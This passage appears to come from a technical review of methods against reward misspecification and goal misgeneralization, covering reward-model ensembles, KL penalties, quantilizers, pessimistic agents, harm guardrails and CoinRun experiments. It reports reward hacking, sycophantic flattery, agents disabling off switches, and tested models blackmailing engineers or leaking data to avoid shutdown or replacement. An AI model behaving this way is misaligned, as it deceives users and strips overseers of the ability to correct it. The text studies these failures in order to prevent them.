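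Newer *distributional* reward models are designed to separate these sources by predicting a distribution of possible scores for each answer. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) measures variation in human preferences by the width of each model's distribution, and missing knowledge by how much several such models differ. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) argues that width alone is a poor measure, because even a narrow distribution leaves the ranking in doubt if it overlaps with those of other answers. A wide one matters little if it lies far above all the others. In the paper's tests, penalising overlap worked better than penalising width.

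None of this removes errors that all the models share, and some methods assume they don't occur. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats disagreement among models and among annotators separately, but assumes that the error in the reward never exceeds the measured uncertainty. This assumption fails for the padded list, because the three models' scores hardly differ and are all at least six points too high.

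Banerjee and colleagues treat each score as the true reward plus independent noise that averages zero. Their training method keeps the language model closer to its original behaviour wherever the reward is uncertain. In a simulation with three possible answers, this cut the chance of ending up worse than before training from 39% to 0.15%. They also trained GPT-2 80 times with the method and 80 times without it, and the results varied less with the method. The method helps against noise, but it assumes that the ensemble's members have no flaws in common.

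Pessimism can also backfire in later training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on fixed data hacked their rewards more when training continued on new answers. This later training maximised the ensemble's plain mean, and the models quickly found answers that some ensemble members scored too highly.

### CVaR over a learned reward distribution

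*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) combines a distributional reward model with a tail-risk objective. Its method, UA-PbRL, starts from how often people compared each recorded run of a robot. A run that won 3 of 4 comparisons and one that won 75 of 100 both won 75%, but if the counts alone determine the uncertainty, the standard deviation is about 19 percentage points for the first and 4 for the second. The method turns this uncertainty into a distribution of rewards for each step, then trains the robot to maximise CVaR at 10% over the resulting returns. The worst returns therefore reflect both uncertainty about the reward and chance in the robot's movements.

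One test used a simulated four-legged robot whose direct route crossed a risky region. The table gives averages over 100 runs with each of four seeds. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean reward, worst 10% of runs | Steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58.4 |
| Ensemble of reward models, risk-averse training | −1,677 | −2,592 | 51.2 |
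| UA-PbRL without CVaR | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53.2 |
| UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 |

Even without CVaR, UA-PbRL did much better than the ordinary reward model in the worst 10% of runs, but it spent almost as much time in the risky region. Adding CVaR cut that time by more than half and improved the worst runs further, but slightly lowered the mean reward.

The test does not show whether the robot avoided the region because it was noisy, unfamiliar or unpopular, since it was all three. Xu and colleagues made the region risky by adding random disturbances to the robot's movements there. Runs through it were therefore more varied, and any particular one would have appeared in fewer comparisons. The computer-generated preferences also took the number of risky steps into account. A harmful region with no random disturbances and many favorable comparisons would have had a narrow distribution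 and a high score.

Xu and colleagues also tuned two language models, of 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 280 prompts covering 14 kinds of harm. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the answers from UA-PbRL to those from ordinary training. Xu and colleagues think this is because harmful sentences are rare in the preference data, so the rewards for them are uncertain and CVaR discourages them. That explanation doesn't apply to flattery, because raters see it often and tend to like it.

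### Harms that no rater sees

Suppose the courier's designers replace its points with five reward models, trained on ratings from customers who care about speed and intact parcels. The customers never connect the toxic residue on their doorsteps with the courier's route. If they have rated many deliveries that came through the chemical plant, all five models score that route highly, and the lowest score is about as high as the mean. If nobody has rated such a delivery, the models may disagree and the robot may stay away. But the models may treat a trip through the plant like any other quick delivery, in which case they will probably all score it highly. An ensemble therefore doesn't reliably protect against a harm that the reward leaves out.

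Ensemble disagreement has a better record on reward hacking. It can reveal a trick that exploits a quirk of one model if the others lack that quirk, and the experiments since 2023 show real reductions in over-optimisation. But it misses tricks that exploit something in the data the models share. If the courier scans parcels as delivered without leaving the depot, five models trained on scanning records will all give this a high score. A sixth model, trained on customers' reports of what reached them, would give it a low score, and the worst-case rule would then block it. The plain mean might not, since the five high scores would outweigh the low one.

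An ensemble trained only on ChatGPT's thumbs-up data would likewise have given high scores to GPT-4o's flattery, however many members it had. OpenAI's expert testers played the role of that sixth model, but OpenAI overruled them.

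## Staying near trusted behaviour: penalties, quantilizers and pessimistic agents

When every reward model in an ensemble makes the same mistake, comparing their scores doesn't reveal it. A developer can still limit the damage by keeping the agent close to behaviour that people already consider acceptable, an approach called *conservatism*. Nobody has to work out the true reward, but the people whose behaviour the agent stays close to must rarely or never do the harmful thing.

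Suppose the bridge is closed and the courier's designers have records of 10,000 trips by human couriers. On 9,999 trips, the human took the road, which earns 6 points. On the other trip, the human took a wrong turn through the chemical plant, which earns 6.5 points under the proxy and −1,000 under the true reward.

### A penalty for unusual behaviour

Developers usually measure how far an agent has moved from trusted behaviour with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

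D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) )

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and π₀(a) is the probability under a *reference policy*, in this case the human couriers' habits. If the two policies are the same, the divergence is zero. For a robot that goes through the plant on half of all days it is 3.9, and for one that always does it is 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. The robot then maximises

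mean proxy return − (1/β) · D(π‖π₀)

so a smaller β means a stronger penalty. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(βr(a)), where r(a) is the proxy reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, the plant's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000. The penalty protects people's doorsteps fairly well, although nothing in the objective mentions residue.

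That protection depends on the plant's advantage being small. If going through the plant earned 20 points instead of 6.5, the same penalty would let the robot do so on 99% of days.

### Which reward errors the penalty covers

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that a policy trained with such a penalty is also the best policy for a different reward, chosen by an imaginary adversary to make the achievable return low. Unlike the adversary behind CVaR, which can change only probabilities, this one changes the rewards. The adversary is penalized for departing from the original reward, and for a widely used policy penalty, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially with the size of the reduction in reward.

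Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out exactly which changes the adversary can make. With a KL penalty, they have to satisfy

Σ π₀(a) · e^(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1

in every situation, where Δ(a) is the amount the adversary takes off the reward for action a. A negative Δ(a) adds to the reward. For every reward function in this set, the policy's mean return is at least as high as the penalised objective was under the original reward.

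All the terms in the sum are positive, so none can exceed 1. The reward for an action can therefore never fall by more than (1/β) · ln(1/π₀(a)). The adversary also has to make up for each cut by raising other rewards. At β = 1, it can take 5 points off the plant if it adds 0.015 to the road, or 9 points if it adds 1.7, but it cannot take off 9.3.

The plant's score is wrong by 1,006.5 points. Raising the ceiling above that would require a penalty about 110 times as strong, and the robot would then copy the human couriers almost exactly. We could also bring the true reward into the set by adding about 997 points to both routes, which changes no preferences. But then the guarantee is only that the robot's true mean return is at least −991, barely better than going through the plant every day. The robot does much better, averaging 5.8, but only because the plant's advantage under the proxy is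 small.

The choice of reference policy matters as much as the strength of the penalty. A common variant rewards an agent for acting randomly, which amounts to a KL penalty whose reference takes every action equally often. Çağatan and Zhao tried this when training language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on their grid puzzles, but the models still gamed the observed reward, settling on a rewarding strategy before they had come across the safe one.

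### Rare answers with enormous scores

For language models, the reference policy is normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty can make up for errors in the reward model. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and find that the answer depends on how often the reference model produces outputs for which this error is very large.

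An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose this chance is 1/t³, and compare it with a light-tailed error for which it is e^(−t). In both cases, let the tuned model give an answer with an error above t on a fraction 10/t of occasions and otherwise behave as before. That adds at least 10 points to its average score. The table shows the KL divergence, calculated from the formula above:

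| Threshold t | How often the model gives such an answer | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model can gain its 10 points for almost no penalty by very rarely giving a vastly overrated answer. Kwa and colleagues proved that this works for any heavy-tailed score, however large the gain and however small the permitted divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average is then no higher than before training. "Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing of value, though the rare answers could also do harm.

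This fits the condition that Brekelmans and colleagues derived. If the error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the sum of π₀(a) · e^(βΔ(a)) is infinite for every β above zero, so no penalty, however strong, brings the true reward into the protected set.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then gradually weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence is a demanding condition. In one of their examples, the scores are right on average at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have any error. The highest scores then all belong to mediocre answers that the scorer happened to overrate.

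Tests on two open reward models found little sign of heavy tails. One model, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 answers from a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A search for high-scoring nonsense strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Using that string 1% of the time would raise the average by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35. But over-optimisation still occurs with reward models like these, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the models' errors are not independent of quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does.

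Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it can also introduce an error. Stock market profits really are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with a capped reward would treat all losses beyond the cap as equally bad.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also penalises unusual answers, in a setting where a language model writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score. It subtracts a small amount from the scores of typical answers and a large amount from the scores of atypical ones. This works if the reduced score never exceeds the true reward and stays close to it for good answers.

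Flattery would be hard to stop in either of these ways. If the reference policy already flatters users in 10% of its answers, a policy that always flatters them has a KL divergence from it of only 2.3 nats, and a flattering answer is not unusual. So penalizing departures from the reference policy helps with omitted harms and reward hacking when the behaviour is rare in that policy and the proxy reward for it is moderate.

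The same holds for resistance to correction. If the reference policy never disables the off switch, any policy that sometimes does has infinite KL divergence from the reference policy. But a language model gives almost every text some small probability, so an agent built on one would face a finite penalty, which a large enough reward could outweigh.

### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Under a KL penalty, a high enough proxy reward can make a rare action common. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent that prevents this, the *quantilizer*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by how common each is in the distribution. With q = 1, the agent copies the trusted behaviour. As q shrinks towards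 zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that ever occurs in the distribution.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything below the top fraction q and rescaling the rest multiplies no probability by more than 1/q. If h(a) is the harm that the proxy leaves out, and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) · h(a) = (1/q) · Σ D(a) · h(a)

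A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if the designers don't know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

We can see how tight the bound is by changing the couriers' records so that 8,999 trips took the road for 6 points, 1,000 took a side street for 6.4, and one went through the plant for 6.5. The plant ranks first, which is the worst case for the bound. Harm is the proxy reward minus the true reward.

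| Fraction q | Chance of the plant | Expected harm per day | True mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying the couriers) | 0.01% | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10 | −3.7 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 101 | −94 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 1,006.5 | −1,000 |

Here copying the couriers is best, because the side street is only slightly better than the road. If the side street earned 10 points and the plant 10.5, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have a true mean of 9.0, compared with 6.3 for copying the couriers. If the plant earned a million points, the same quantilizer would still go there on only one day in a thousand, because the proxy affects how actions are ranked but not the limit of D(a)/q on each action's probability.

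*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization when the hidden part of the reward can be arbitrarily bad but not arbitrarily good. Some methods that look similar have no guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes an agent that adds a bonus for common actions to its reward and then picks the single best action. If all the hidden harm lies in that action, the agent causes it every time.

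### When a factor of 1/q is too much

A bound on how much the risk can increase is of little use if the risk starts too high. If human operators cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could cause one once in a thousand. The bound helps even less against harm that trusted people cause regularly. If human couriers used the plant on every tenth trip, without knowing that it did damage, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could use it on every trip.

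The factor also multiplies when the agent makes a series of choices. Suppose a harmful route requires ten turns, and a human courier takes each one a tenth of the time. A human would follow the whole route by chance once in ten billion trips. A robot that quantilizes each turn separately, with q = 0.1, could follow it every time if it ranked each of those turns highest. Quantilizing over complete trips avoids this. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to problems with many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

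Hidden benefits can undermine the guarantee too. Suppose some of the couriers' trips did great unrecorded good and others great unrecorded harm, so that the average looked harmless. A quantilizer might drop the good trips and keep the bad ones. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the demonstrations exactly has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* suggests that this is the realistic case for a fully general, autonomous AI, whose actions could have complicated effects far into the future.

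Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading proxy. A car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being further to the right. A one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. In a pinball game, a player could score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true reward penalised. In all three tasks, agents that maximised the proxy gamed it, and the quantilizers did better.

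On the hopping task, a quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat plain imitation of all of them. On the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one for which the theory gives a guarantee, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

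A quantilizer therefore protects against omitted harms and reward hacking more firmly than a KL penalty does, as long as the trusted people seldom behave in those ways. The courier would scan parcels without leaving the depot at most 1/q times as often as a human. A quantilizer is also unlikely to resist correction drastically. MIRI gives the example of an AI with an incentive to seize control of resources. A quantilizer will seldom do this if it is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

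A quantilizer can allow milder forms of resistance, such as taking the back street, which avoids the operator who recalls the robot on 5% of days. If human couriers took that street on one trip in ten for their own reasons, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranked routes by CVaR at 5% would take it every day.

### Pessimism about anything unprecedented

A quantilizer limits how often harmful things happen. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that, with high probability, never does certain harmful things. The agent keeps a posterior over world models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. It takes the most probable models until they cover a chosen share of the posterior, say 95%, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models.

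Such an agent would never try anything new, so it also has a *mentor*, a person or policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and uses them to estimate the mentor's return. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case return of zero.

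Suppose the mentor has always taken the road, so no trip has ever gone through the plant. One of the agent's models is the true one, in which the plant earns its usual proxy reward. Another makes the same predictions until somebody enters the plant, after which all rewards are always zero. Both models fit all past observations equally well, so their relative probability has not changed. If the agent's set includes the second model, entering the plant has a worst-case return of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

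The same reasoning works for any event that a sufficiently simple program could recognise in the agent's history. Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem comes down to this:

P(the agent is the first to cause the event) ≤ (share of the posterior left out) / (prior probability of the model that predicts zero reward after the event)

If that model has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the agent leaves out 1 in 100,000 of its posterior, the risk is at most 1% over the agent's whole lifetime. The designers never have to describe the event. But the model of a more complicated event is likely to have a lower prior probability, so the agent has to be more pessimistic.

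The theorem assumes that the agent's collection contains the true world model and the matching model for each event, and that real rewards never fall to zero. Its protection against a catastrophe also assumes that the mentor will not cause it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they don't bound how long this takes, so the agent might need help for a very long time.

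They present no practical algorithm for a powerful agent. Computing the posterior is intractable for a large enough collection of models. Extreme caution also reduces performance, and they cite earlier experiments in which planning for the worst case did more harm than good. A pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented good outcomes as readily as unprecedented harmful ones, much as a cautious robot in Lavaland would avoid a pot of gold.

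The agent is pessimistic about how much proxy reward it will get, but not about whether the proxy is the right goal. It avoids omitted harms and new forms of reward hacking because they are unprecedented, so this protection ends once there is a precedent. If the mentor has gone through the plant even once, the theorem no longer applies to entering it, and the agent may go through the plant more often than the mentor did. Cohen and Hutter show this kind of drift with a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails. If heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, the agent learns to favour heads, however pessimistic it is.

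The pessimistic agent has the strongest result of the three designs on resistance to correction. Cohen and Hutter proved that, with the same high probability, causing an unprecedented event does not help the agent pursue its reward. If nobody has ever disabled the agent's off switch, the agent would therefore expect to gain nothing from disabling it. The result doesn't cover familiar behaviour that happens to avoid correction, such as taking a back street that the mentor has often used.

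### A cautious estimate of harm

Cohen later worked on a version that separates harm from reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied a *guardrail*, a program that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is too high. The guardrail holds several theories about the world, and these may include different interpretations of "harm". Suppose the courier proposes a trip through the plant, and the guardrail blocks anything with more than a 5% chance of harm (the numbers are invented):

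| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 9% | 2% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is 1.4%, so a guardrail based on it would allow the trip. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Theory D has 1% of the total probability. If α is 5%, the guardrail drops D, puts the chance of harm at no more than 2%, and allows the trip. If α is 0.4%, it keeps D and blocks the trip.

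They proved that, with probability 1 − δ, this estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm at every step, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior probability is 10% and the designers accept a 5% risk that the bound fails, α must be below 0.5%. If the prior probability is zero, no value of α is small enough.

In a test over 10,000 simulated episodes, an agent chose among ten slot machines and tried to win as much as it could, but a payout above a certain size blew the machine up. The setup imitates a conflict between profit and safety. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it allowed frequent explosions. With values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail's threshold also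 matters, because a 10% chance of an explosion at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The guardrail also needs data about harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" are different theories that make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. If the records miss a harm, the evidence favours the second theory, which is wrong. The courier's designers are in this position if nobody connects the toxic residue with its deliveries. As long as the records have never failed, a small enough α keeps both theories under consideration, so the guardrail could block a first attempt to tamper with the records.

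The guardrail might also develop aims of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a design called Scientist AI. Its predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, and training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it. The predictor also treats most text as evidence that somebody said something, rather than as fact. When the predictor serves as a guardrail, the system withholds an output if the predicted risk of harm from releasing it exceeds the risk from staying silent by too much.

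The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous because of hidden goals. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training would not encourage this. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or misuse, and it measures safety against what the data support, which may not match reality. The paper gives requirements for preparing the data but not a finished algorithm.

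A predictor like this could help with harms that the proxy doesn't measure. One that had learned some toxicology might predict residue on doorsteps before any customer complained, and it could count disabling an off switch as a harm. But if the courier behind the guardrail still maximises its proxy reward, it has an incentive to find harmful plans that the guardrail rates as safe. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed as an open problem how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

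## CoinRun: a correct reward and a wrong learned goal

The methods discussed so far deal with a reward that may be wrong. An agent can also learn a wrong goal from a correct reward. The best-known demonstration uses a video game called CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and earns a reward only by reaching the single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle along the way ends the level.

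Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay against the wall at the right-hand end of the level. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random, reachable place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

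The agent often touched the coin because it lay in the agent's path. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive, since it kept running right past the coin. The original agent may have learned to value the coin a little, because it missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see the coin would have.

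### A failure that the reward can see

The courier earns 8 points when it scans parcels as delivered without leaving the depot, while the CoinRun agent earns zero when it runs past the coin. Langosco and colleagues use this difference in reward to separate the two failures. Bad behaviour scores highly when the reward is wrong, but an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it.

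The low score comes too late, however. Training adjusted the agent only on levels where running right and seeking the coin were the same thing. Suppose that a policy for each goal completes 96% of those levels and dies on the other 4%. Both have a mean return of 9.6, and both have the same CVaR at 5%:

(0.04 × 0 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.05 = 2

Any other risk measure would also score the two policies equally, because they have the same returns on every training level. In the courier example, such ties arose because the reward left something out. Here, the reward would distinguish the two policies if training included even one level with the coin somewhere else.

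A tail-risk objective can help if training includes a few levels where the coin is out of place. Suppose these are 2% of levels, the policy that runs right misses the coin in half of them, the coin-seeking policy always gets it, and neither policy ever dies. The mean return is then 10 for the coin-seeker and 9.9 for the policy that runs right, while CVaR at 5% is 10 for the coin-seeker and 8 for the other, a difference 20 times larger. But if both policies also die on 5% of levels, those deaths make up the entire worst 5%, so CVaR is zero for both and only the mean is still higher for the coin-seeker.

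In practice, training on average reward worked well when the training levels varied a little. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure in Langosco and colleagues' experiment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere. Mazes required more variety. A simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading there unless the cheese could appear across quite a large region during training.

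### Doubt in the training signal and doubt in the agent

An ensemble of reward models would not have prevented the failure either. Reward models trained on the training levels would all score a completed level highly, so their scores would not reveal the problem. Even if they disagreed, training would combine their scores into one number and use it to adjust a network that turns images into moves and then plays without the reward models. Their disagreement can affect what the network learns to do on the training levels, but it does not make the network unsure of its goal on a new level.

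Langosco and colleagues found a related mismatch between two parts of a single agent. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the actor learns to choose moves that lead to more reward than the critic estimated. The critic gave its highest values to the end of the level, with no discernible difference when a coin was there. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. By the critic's estimates, it should have stopped just in front of the wall, but it went straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. If an actor can depart from its own critic's estimates in a new situation, we can't count on it to reflect uncertainty in those estimates.

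An agent that plans over explicit reward hypotheses, like the robot in Lavaland, remains uncertain about its goal after training. It could consider "the coin is worth 10 points" and "the end of the level is worth 10 points" equally likely. If a level continued after the agent took the coin, the agent could satisfy both hypotheses by collecting the coin on its way to the end. In CoinRun the coin ends the level, so the agent has to choose, and either choice earns 5 points on average. If it could ask which goal is right before choosing, it would earn 10 points, minus any penalty for asking.

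This requires the agent to have a hypothesis about the coin. A network that learns rewards from the training images may associate reward with the wall instead, as the critic did, and several such networks may all make the same mistake. An agent that can compute the true reward does not need to be uncertain about it, because it can look up the coin's value and plan a route to the coin. The CoinRun agent had no access to the true reward while it played.

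Conservatism has the same limitation if it acts only during training. A penalty for departing from human play would not distinguish the two goals, because people also run right when the coin is at the end. An agent with a mentor might do better, because it could hand over control when the coin appears somewhere new.

### Training where the agent loses most

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, change the training levels instead. Their method depends on *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level:

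G(π; θ) = the maximum over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level and V(π; θ) is the average return of policy π in it. An adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. Consider a mouse that should find the cheese but has learned to run to the top left corner:

| Level | Best possible return | The mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
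| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary picks the second level, where the mouse can improve only by learning to look for the cheese. An adversary that minimized return could just as well pick the third level, where nothing the mouse does affects the return.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried that too, in the closest available test of a tail-averse objective over levels. In most runs, unsolvable mazes came to fill about 80% of the adversary's collection, though only 18% of ordinary levels are unsolvable. The agents neither learned the right goal nor became competent on ordinary levels. CVaR over a fixed set of levels is a milder objective, but unsolvable levels would be a problem for it too. If 18% of levels are unsolvable and no return is below zero, the worst 5% of returns are all zero, so CVaR at 5% is zero for every policy.

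The paper proves that regret avoids the problem in principle. To see how training on the average can fail, suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops at some policy within ε of the best average return. If α is the share of *distinguishing levels*, in which pursuing the wrong goal loses reward, a policy with the wrong goal loses at most α on average. Training may therefore settle on that policy if, for example, α is 0.1% and ε is 1%.

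With minimax regret, the adversary chooses levels in response to the policy, so it does not matter how rare the distinguishing levels were originally. Because the agent sees the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, with zero regret. A policy within ε of that ideal has regret of at most ε in each level, so its average return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels, including mixtures that training never used.

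### Results in three mazes

The experiments used three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, so the mouse could learn to look for the dish. In the third, the mouse earned reward only for opening chests and used up a key on each. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth collecting. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

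Agents given ordinary training on random levels learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest mazes unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, though 1% was enough in the dish mazes. In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods produced agents with the right goal at 1%, and some did so with far fewer distinguishing levels. The strongest method also made edited copies of high-regret levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It did well in all three kinds of maze when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training in the dish mazes did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

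Developers can seldom calculate the best possible return, so the more practical version of the method substitutes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level. In the chest mazes, an agent with many keys and few chests rarely earned a high return by chance, so the adversary's estimate of its regret was too low. The editing method then did worse than ordinary training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimate that identifies difficult levels better. Combined with a new way of generating levels, it consistently beat earlier methods, especially in larger environments.

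The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary can produce. The regret-based methods failed when training started without any distinguishing levels and the edits could not create one, but the editing method succeeded from the same start when edits could move the cheese anywhere. The designers don't need to know which wrong goal the agent might learn, but their level generator must be able to vary whatever distinguishes that goal from the right one. For example, a CoinRun generator that always puts the coin at the end of the level will never reveal that an agent has learned to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

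Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the new levels. They acknowledge that it may not be, since designers are most likely to have got the reward wrong for unusual situations. For cases where every level available before deployment fits both goals, they suggest looking at other approaches, such as agents that recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert.

### Which goal an agent picks up

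*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that fits several goals may produce an agent with the wrong one. Small details of the set-up can decide which goal the agent learns, which makes it hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape. In the dish mazes, the agent's input showed the dish in six layers and the cheese in one. When the dish also had a single layer, even ordinary training was fairly robust.

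*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied the question with 108 agents. Each learned to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, and most then trained on a second object. Every agent then chose between two objects in each of 276 test environments. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of cases, a simple scoring of the objects correctly predicted which object in a new pair an agent would choose more often.

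Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. The agent still valued features of the first object after the second stage of training, even if the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new feature, so reversing the order of training could change what the agent ended up pursuing. Language models also go through several stages of training, so this is a reason for care with them, although they are very different from agents in mazes with a few coloured shapes.

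### Values that carry over in language models

The nearest equivalent to CoinRun for language models is an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to express the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained each copy on a different set of documents, one explaining the preferences as a liking for affordable things and the other as a liking for American things. The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second favoured pro-American positions in politics. The cheese data fitted both values, and the documents determined which one each model learned.

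They then tested the technique on a safety problem in which a language model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking confidential data. Documents explaining the intended values, followed by training on examples of good conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced the rate nearly as much.

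OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on the same number about AIs that behave badly. They then trained both in reasoning, mathematics and coding. The first copy gave better answers to questions resembling the documents, but the two copies' scores did not differ significantly when they worked as agents. This does not contradict Li and colleagues, because OpenAI left out safety training and so had no counterpart to the conversations that made the documents effective in their study.

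Anthropic compared several remedies after its Claude 4 models blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model refusing to misbehave in scenarios that closely resembled the tests. The average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 85 million tokens of such data reduced it to about 1%.

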